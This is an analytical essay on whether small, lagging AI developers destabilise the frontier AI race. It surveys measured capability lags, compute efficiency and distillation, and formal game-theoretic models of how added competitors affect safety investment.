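# Do small developers with limited frontier AI capability destabilise the AI race?

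## What is a small frontier developer, and what would it mean to destabilise a race?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to build more capable general-purpose AI systems than their rivals, and to build them sooner. Imagine a race with two developers tied for the lead and a third eight months behind, with perhaps a tenth of their computing power. The third developer's systems are good enough to sell and to worry a defence ministry, but hardly anyone expects it to win. In response, the two leaders might hurry or cut their testing short, or one of them might consider sabotaging the third developer. They might also carry on as before, since each already had a rival to worry about.

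The answer matters for any plan to slow AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower progress in capability so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts. The usual objection from inside the industry is that a laboratory that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes this objection as its starting point. Later that month Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI, but it sets no penalties and does not address the pace of development. If the leaders also fear losing their position to a developer eight months behind, an agreement among themselves may not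 be enough to slow development.

### Leaders, followers and lag

The frontier consists of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A leader is a developer or state whose best system is at the frontier; OpenAI and Anthropic are current examples. A follower builds systems near the frontier but behind the leaders. "Small developer" here means a follower with far fewer resources than the leaders, so a giant company that has fallen behind is a follower but not a small developer. A university group training models far below the frontier is not a follower. "Near" is vague, so some cases will be arguable.

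Lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning model", a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other laboratories had their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. However, Epoch AI doubts that this sort of copying is enough to close the gap.

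A follower's lag in time is different from its gap in test scores, though the two are easily confused. If the frontier rises steadily by *r* points a month on some test and the follower is *L* months behind, the gap is *r* × *L* points. If everyone's pace doubles and the lag stays the same, the gap in points doubles.

In June 2025, South Korea's government launched a contest for home-grown models that would reach about 95 percent of the performance of the world's top systems. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that a vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, has since said that the pace rose exponentially after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026 and that the gap had widened. It is unclear from his remark whether Korean developers fell more months behind or whether each month of lag now means a larger capability gap. The distinction matters because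 a leader that fears being overtaken should watch the lag and how fast it shrinks, whereas one worried about losing customers today should look at the capability gap.

### Four kinds of follower

A commercial laboratory lives by selling access to its models, and what it threatens is the leaders' revenue. Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up, is a candidate. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests, while the much larger SK Telecom and LG AI Research scored 35 and 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. So a small firm can outscore far richer ones, at least on an index. (The government still cut Motif from its contest, with the lowest overall mark, and Motif has objected.)

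Other laboratories publish open weights, meaning that they release a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a familiar example. A leader can buy or outspend a commercial competitor, but neither a purchase nor sabotage can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Open models can also put commercial pressure on the leaders, because users need not pay the developer for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both released cheaper models on 22 September 2026, days after their chiefs had called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* describes both companies as facing stiff competition from low-cost models, particularly Chinese ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because a low-cost model may not have open weights, and releasing a cheaper model does not necessarily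 advance the frontier faster.

A state-backed national project can continue without customers for as long as the government funds it. South Korea plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) on one from March 2027, with a single lead developer chosen by competitive tender, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion is for training data, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Nam describes the aim as a model able to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, while Reuters describes it more ambitiously as a model "with leading performance". If Nam's version is closer to the truth, the project would be competing with other followers, and any pressure it put on the leaders would be indirect. Parliament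 has yet to approve the budget.

Some small laboratories are founded for the sake of safety. Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with what its website calls "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives the company's reported funding as about $8 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts its staff at a little over 50. In August 2026, Globes also reported an investor's claim that a first model was days away. Until outsiders can test such a model, the company is a follower only in ambition. It is still an interesting case because it intends to keep safety ahead of capability, yet has investors who, according to Globes, want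 to see progress towards a product.

These kinds of developer overlap a good deal. Motif, a private firm, entered a state contest, and a national project could publish its weights. A developer's effect on the race depends on who funds it, what it does with its models, and whether it answers to a government that has enemies.

### Three meanings of "destabilise"

A race is stable when no party gains by speeding up or building more in response to the others. A follower destabilises it if the leaders respond by going faster or dropping safeguards. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain how this could happen among companies. Careful development takes time and money that a company could have spent on getting to market. The more a company gains by being first, the more it loses by being careful, so competition weakens the incentive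 to take care. They also concede that being first may not be worth much, since a later entrant can free-ride on the pioneer's research, in which case there is less of a race to destabilise.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that, in a race between states, officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative seemed to be lagging behind a rival. This is a plausible guess about how officials would reason. The side that is behind may also be the one that takes less care over safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

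Crisis stability means that no party gains by attacking first. In nuclear strategy, the term usually applies to a narrow case, in which two governments in a tense dispute might each fire because they fear the other is about to. With AI, the more common worry is preventive action, where a state attacks because waiting will leave it worse off, even if its rival plans no attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and that some governments might act to prevent this if they saw it coming. The attack could be a missile strike or covert sabotage in a data centre. A state leading the race might attack a follower to stop it catching up, or a follower that cannot catch up might attack the leader to stop it pulling further ahead.

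Capability can also spread to actors who use it to cause harm, whatever the leading developers do. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats these "rogue actors" as a danger separate from rivalry between states. A criminal group needs only a model that is good enough for the crime, and a follower's model may well be. For this danger, the followers' lag behind the leaders is the time everyone else has to prepare.

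The third developer from the opening case shows why it helps to keep these meanings separate. Suppose it publishes the weights of a model that is eight months behind the frontier. A gang that neither leader would knowingly serve downloads the model and removes its safeguards, so the danger from spread increases. Crisis stability hardly changes, because both leaders have had something as good for eight months, the release doesn't threaten either with defeat, and attacking the developer would not recover any of the copies. Race stability may or may not suffer, depending on whether the free model takes the leaders' customers.

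Suppose instead that a government hostile to one of the leaders runs the same developer and keeps the weights under guard. The weights don't spread, but if that leader comes to believe the developer is catching up, it has a motive to wreck the facility while it still can.

A remedy for one kind of instability can make another worse. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that pursuing strategic stability (roughly, crisis stability and arms-race stability together) could undermine efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and vice versa. Similarly, an AI leader that shared its best model with smaller states might remove their reason to sabotage it, but would also give many more actors access to the model.

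### Deterrence and the nuclear comparison

Arguments about who would attack whom soon involve deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that the harm and risks of an act outweigh its benefits. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when a government promises to answer any theft of model weights with sanctions. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a laboratory guards its weights well enough to defeat most thieves. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces the two terms to the political scientist Glenn Snyder in 1961. In a rough model, an attack succeeds with probability *p* and brings the attacker a benefit *B*, while the victim retaliates with probability *q* and inflicts harm *C*. The attack is not worthwhile when *p* × *B* is less than *q* × *C*. Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *q* or *C*. *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study, reports that some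 classic theorists thought denial more persuasive because an opponent can see defences but has to guess at intentions. If they were right, that is somewhat reassuring for small developers, because a company of fifty people has little means of punishing an attacker but can still protect its weights.

People turn to nuclear history because it offers a long record of a similar arrangement, with two enormous arsenals and several small ones. Strategists spent decades debating whether a small force could deter a great power, and whether small forces gave the superpowers a reason to build more. Similar questions arise about AI followers, and much of the vocabulary used to discuss them comes from that period. The comparison is limited because a bomb of an old design can still destroy a city, whereas a model that is a year out of date may not be useful against a newer one.

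### The rival answers

One view is that followers add pressure, because every extra developer gives the leaders another reason to hurry and is another possible target or source of leaks. A second is that followers are irrelevant, because the leaders are racing each other and ignore developers that cannot win. A third is that followers restrain or check the leaders, because a capable third party can reduce the advantage of coming first or give other states a way to resist the winner.

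The same model can produce more than one of these. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, additional laboratories create pressure by strengthening each laboratory's incentive to race. The model also produces restraint if every laboratory publishes its findings at once, because all of them then slow to the pace they would have kept under a common rule. Actual open-weights developers are far from meeting that condition, since they publish their own work but the leaders do not publish theirs.

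Whether a lagging developer is irrelevant to the race depends partly on whether the leaders are level with each other. Askell and colleagues consider races with no finish line, in which companies compete to stay ahead, and note that the further the front-runner is from second place, the less incentive it has to trade safety for speed. With a single leader, a long lag therefore makes the follower fairly harmless. If two leaders are level, the distance to second place is already zero, however far behind the third developer is. Two level firms may also race without a follower. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, tied firms pause while their capabilities are only a little beyond what safety work can handle, and race once they are well past it. A follower's effect is whatever it adds to that, which could be very little. The effect could be much larger if the follower belongs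 to a hostile state, since an eight-month lead over an enemy's laboratory is less reassuring than the same lead over an ally's.

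## How far behind are the smaller developers, and why can they keep up?

By most recent measures, the closest followers are about four to seven months behind the leaders. Nearly all of these measures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. This largely overlaps with comparing small developers with large ones, though some large companies, such as Alibaba, also publish weights. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute (computing power) in 2025 as two Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

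### The measured lags

From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the world's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. The method favours the open models because it counts one as level if it came out ahead in just 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

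The gap in points gives a similar estimate of the lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Six or seven months is probably the better estimate of when a follower has matched a leader, rather than when it might have.

Individual models show the same pattern. The table uses Epoch AI's scores. The top model in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. The margins of error are several points, so each row is only a rough comparison.

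| Open-weight model | Developer | Release | Score | Leading closed model with a similar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 (147.3) |

The lag is shorter on the Artificial Analysis index, for a slightly later model. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, level with an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model had scored 60.

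*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate is based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months before. AISI also ran both models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI warns against drawing inferences about other abilities. It also leaves unresolved whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models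 in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The cyber lag may have stopped shrinking since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026, though on a different set of tests.

Strong results on general benchmarks can hide a gap in offensive cyber capability. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. The release seemed to contradict Amodei, but when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks,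 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

The lag between countries is longer and varies more. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Public benchmarks probably also make the smaller developers look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. The LessWrong post also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the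 gap, because private testers often rely on outside companies to run open models, and those companies may run them badly.

All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and much less certain.

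### Why cheaper training helps both sides

Every year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and better chips reduce the price of that compute. Training a model to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). So a smaller developer with a modest, constant budget can eventually afford to train what only the leaders could train before.

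The leaders benefit from the same savings, however. Pilz and colleagues write performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money invested in compute and *f* improves over time. As *f* improves, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The performance achieved with a given investment also rises, including for whoever invests most (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had earlier described the same two effects for training data.

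Suppose some capability, such as finding software flaws unaided, appears once performance passes a threshold. The largest investor crosses it first. A developer with a moderate budget crosses it after further efficiency gains, but by then the largest investor has newer capabilities. Eventually an individual can cross it too. Smaller developers can therefore gain access to one capability after another without ever taking the lead.

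This argument holds only if performance keeps rising and the gains remain useful. If performance on a task has a ceiling, followers can catch up once the leaders reach it. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so leaders at that task have had little to gain since. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may keep customers through their established products even after losing their technical advantage.

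The simple version also assumes that each developer's investment stays constant, that everyone gets efficiency gains equally, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions overstate how well followers can keep up. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. OpenAI also published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4. The third assumption underestimates followers, because they can download or query models they could never have trained.

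*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that growing compute drives most progress at the frontier, while technical improvements matter most below it, where they let smaller, cheaper models match capabilities that already exist. It also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore keep up if it is unusually efficient or the leader is unusually wasteful.

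### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose a leader trains a model with ten times the compute its follower has. If the compute needed to match the model's capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, the follower can match it after *L* years, where *a* to the power *L* equals 10. So *L* = log 10 / log *a*.

*The Closing Window* (2026) lists published estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about 9 for the models with the best algorithms at each date, which gives a lag of just under 13 months.

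This calculation holds the follower's compute fixed, but most developers are increasing theirs. If leader and follower both multiply their compute by *s* each year and stay a factor of ten apart, the lag becomes log 10 / log (*a* × *s*). The last column uses *s* = 4.1, the annual growth for notable models cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag, follower's compute fixed | Lag, both growing 4.1 times a year |
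|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 11 months |
| 9 times | 13 months | 8 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

At the central estimate, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be about eight months behind, a little more than the measured lags. The calculation assumes that capability depends only on compute and algorithms, that both developers learn of each improvement at once, and that an improvement helps a small training run as much as a large one. The last assumption is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many measured gains may come from training at larger scale. If so, a small developer would gain less than the headline factor and be further behind.

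Two real models provide a check on the fixed-compute formula. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. The formula applies because these figures are for individual training runs, and with *a* = 9 it gives a lag of 13 months. But K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, with a score 1.8 points lower. Adding a month and a half for the lower score makes the lag roughly seven months, which would require *a* to be nearly 60, at the top of the published range. The estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, K2.5's score may overstate its capability, or Moonshot may have had help that the formula leaves out.

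### What followers can take from leaders

Smaller developers keep up partly by learning from the leaders. Once a leader shows that something can be done, others try to reproduce it, sometimes with little information about how it was done. A small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind had published the details. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral.

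Epoch AI doubts that copying explains how followers keep up, partly because leaders can copy too. Leaders can read the followers' papers and copy open models more easily than followers can copy closed ones. They also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even a follower that understood a new method perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

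Skill also helps smaller developers keep up with fewer resources. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The company has developed its GLM models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry has worked on a model line.

Open weights let a developer skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from a model that someone else has published. DeepSeek took several of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained them further on the outputs of its own much larger model, R1. The version with 14 billion parameters scored 93.9 percent on a mathematics test, against 97.3 for R1. On a harder test of scientific knowledge, it scored only 59.1 percent against R1's 71.5, and the smallest version scored 33.8.

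Of the ways smaller developers catch up, leading developers complain most about distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model, which might amount to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 4 billion for DeepSeek's distillation with the Qwen models. Google has made similar complaints, and one actor allegedly prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to work out how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East.

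These are accusations by companies with a commercial interest in the matter. Some outside analysts have looked for words and phrases that one model might have picked up from another, and their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence.

How much distillation helps is also uncertain. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, but by less than a factor of ten. A threefold cut would lower the formula's estimate for K2.5 from 13 months to about 7, close to the actual figure. A plausible saving from distillation would therefore be enough to explain the discrepancy, though this doesn't show that Moonshot distilled anything.

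Distillation has limits. Small models can't learn everything a large one can do, and distilled models may do well on particular tests without being as good as the original in general. Much of the ability to reason through long tasks comes from a model's own trial and error in training, which the follower still has to pay for. A leader can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, which leaves followers little to distil.

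### What holds followers back

Compute is the main constraint. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and they need more to serve their customers. The leading American companies will soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. Chinese developers face American export controls, and China's chip industry is behind, although some developers smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that it may be widening.

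The leaders may also pull further ahead by using AI to do AI research. A company with better models and more chips to run them can automate more of its work, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap did not. Epoch AI described the gains from this automation in April 2026 as noticeable at most, but expected them to grow.

Finally, published estimates of the lag compare only released models, and leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons. If a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it and a follower releases its model at once, a public lag of five months means a real lag of eight. If the follower also waits, its delay offsets some of the leader's. Outsiders seldom know either delay, but leaders have more reason to wait, so the public figures probably understate the real lag.

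### Why the lag matters more than the rank

A leading developer deciding whether to spend another three months on safety tests needs to know whether a follower will have the same capability within that time. The follower's rank is of little use here, because a developer in third place might be two weeks behind the leader or two years. The lag is also the time that defenders have to prepare, and in some cases that time has already run out. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

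If a leader stopped, the time followers would need to catch up may differ from the measured lag, because they learn partly from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower whose progress each month is *a* + *δG*. Here *a* is the follower's own research speed (not the efficiency factor above), *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, *G* shrinks and the follower has less to copy, so its progress slows. It catches up after (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months, where *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt.

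In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader, and takes twelve months to catch up once the leader stops. The six and twelve months are assumptions borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 81 percent follows from them. These numbers are less trustworthy than the direction of the effect, which is that a follower relying on the leader slows down as it gets closer. A follower that depended entirely on its own research would not slow down. In another of Gan's examples, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Two followers with the same lag on every benchmark could therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up with a leader that stops, depending on how much of their progress is their own.

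## Does one more competitor make the leaders take more risk?

Four formal models are relevant to race stability because they examine how an extra competitor changes the behaviour of the others. None of them lets competitors attack each other, so they are not relevant to crisis stability. In three of them, extra competitors usually increase the danger. In the fourth, two rivals are the most dangerous case, and having more would be safer.

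### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' safety levels make no difference, because those teams don't finish.

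A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger *μ* means skill matters more compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is small, the teams are so close in ability that skipping precautions can easily decide the race.

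Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals it has. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also raises the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Extra teams make each team less careful because its own carelessness is less likely to be what causes the disaster.

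If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The best team wins and sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. To overtake it, the second team would have to be less safe by more than Δ, and it would rather lose than do that. Extra teams increase the danger here only because they tend to bring the top two closer together. The model draws capabilities at random, so the average gap is *μ*/(*n* + 1).

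In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only the less capable teams then cut corners, and adding teams makes the winner less likely to be one of them. If skill matters enough, extra teams therefore make disaster less likely. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| Chance of disaster when teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
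|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

AI companies today are probably closest to the last row, since they can all test one another's released models, though not the unreleased ones.

Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. When capabilities are public and *μ* is smaller than *e*, average safety is *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). Adding a third team lowers average safety by a quarter, while halving enmity doubles it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies one way to reduce enmity, in which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose they pledge half the prize to causes that each firm values 60 percent as much as its own success. By the paper's formula, effective enmity falls by 37.5 percent, which would more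 than offset the effect of a third team. A new developer is therefore much less of a problem if the others could accept its success than if they would do almost anything to stop it.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In that model, a new team takes nothing from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

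When there are more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. In an invented example, two firms with 50 units each put 40 percent into speed, for a total of 40 units, while four firms with 25 units each put in 60 percent, for a total of 60. The industry has 100 units in both cases, but with four firms AGI arrives sooner and with less safety work behind it.

Firms race once there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the increase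 on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a new competitor can still help in some circumstances if it is a cautious public project. Such a project offers a safer route to AGI and, according to UChicago Harris, encourages private firms to be more careful too. But a government that funds a national project mainly to catch up with the leaders is adding an ordinary competitor. The benefit depends on the project putting safety before speed, and probably on its rivals believing that it will.

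The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits a small developer better when its resources would otherwise have gone to competitors. If advanced chips are scarce, a new national project may buy some that a leader would have bought. Over several years, chipmakers can expand production to meet the extra demand, and the newcomer then adds to the total resources in the race.

### How much safety must a month's delay buy?

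In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Each of *N* laboratories chooses how much of its compute to spend on improving its models. They compete for a commercial prize Π, and each also has a business worth *B* whether or not it wins. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything for all of them.

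The chance that laboratory *i* wins the prize depends on when each one finishes:

*p*ᵢ = exp(−*κT*ᵢ) / Σ exp(−*κT*ⱼ)

Here *T*ᵢ is laboratory *i*'s finishing date in months, the sum runs over all the laboratories, and *κ* measures how much finishing earlier raises a laboratory's chance of winning. Gan sets *κ* at about 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory that finishes later can still win, for instance because customers switch to it.

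A laboratory that finishes a month sooner gets its payoff earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r* (0.25 percent), and improves its odds of winning the prize. When all the laboratories are level, the better odds raise its expected payoff by a proportion *κ*(*N* − 1)Π/(*N*(Π + *NB*)).

Against this, the laboratory weighs the danger that its own speed adds. In the main version of the model, each laboratory contributes one *N*th of the industry's total danger. If slowing the whole industry by a month would remove a certain amount of danger, one laboratory slowing by itself removes only one *N*th of that. It therefore accepts the delay only if the industry-wide reduction is at least *N* times its private gain from speed:

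*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*)

This quantity is the laboratory's hurdle for accepting delay. It increases with the number of laboratories. With a prize worth three times the rest of the business (Π = 3*B*), Gan obtains these results:

| Laboratories | Hurdle, per month of delay | Compute spent on improving models | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
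| Four | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

The hurdle is a reduction in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, so a hurdle of 5.0 percent means a fall of 0.05. If the laboratories agreed on a common pace, their hurdle would be only 0.25 percent.

The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose *κ* so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on improving models. The rest of the table follows from those choices, so none of these figures is a forecast.

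The increase in the hurdle also depends on the assumption that each laboratory's share of the danger shrinks as others join. When Gan instead assumes that each laboratory adds a fixed hazard, his formula gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent for two laboratories, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each laboratory may therefore spend a smaller share of its compute on the race. Total risk still rose in every case he calculated, up to five laboratories, because there were more sources of danger.

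### Why two rivals may be the worst case

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors, a year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. One of his examples is the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone no matter which side built it.

Each of Polborn's *N* players chooses *x*, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful. A catastrophe follows if the highest *x* passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, player *i* wins a prize with probability *x*ᵢ^*α* / Σ *x*ⱼ^*α*, where *α* measures how decisive a stronger technology is. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for surviving without the prize, and *π* for winning it.

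In equilibrium all the players choose the same *x*, even if some want the prize much more than others. A player with tighter restrictions than its most reckless rival can loosen them to the rival's level without adding any risk, because the rival has already set the risk for everyone. The player with the highest *π* therefore determines how loose the restrictions are. For a given *x* to be an equilibrium short of complete recklessness, it must satisfy

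*α* × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*) ≤ *ε*(*x*)

where *ε*(*x*) is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when *x* rises by one percent. The left side is the temptation to loosen restrictions. Leaving out *α* and setting *π* at 0.1, it comes to 0.0238 for two players, 0.0215 for three and 0.0157 for five. For one player it is zero.

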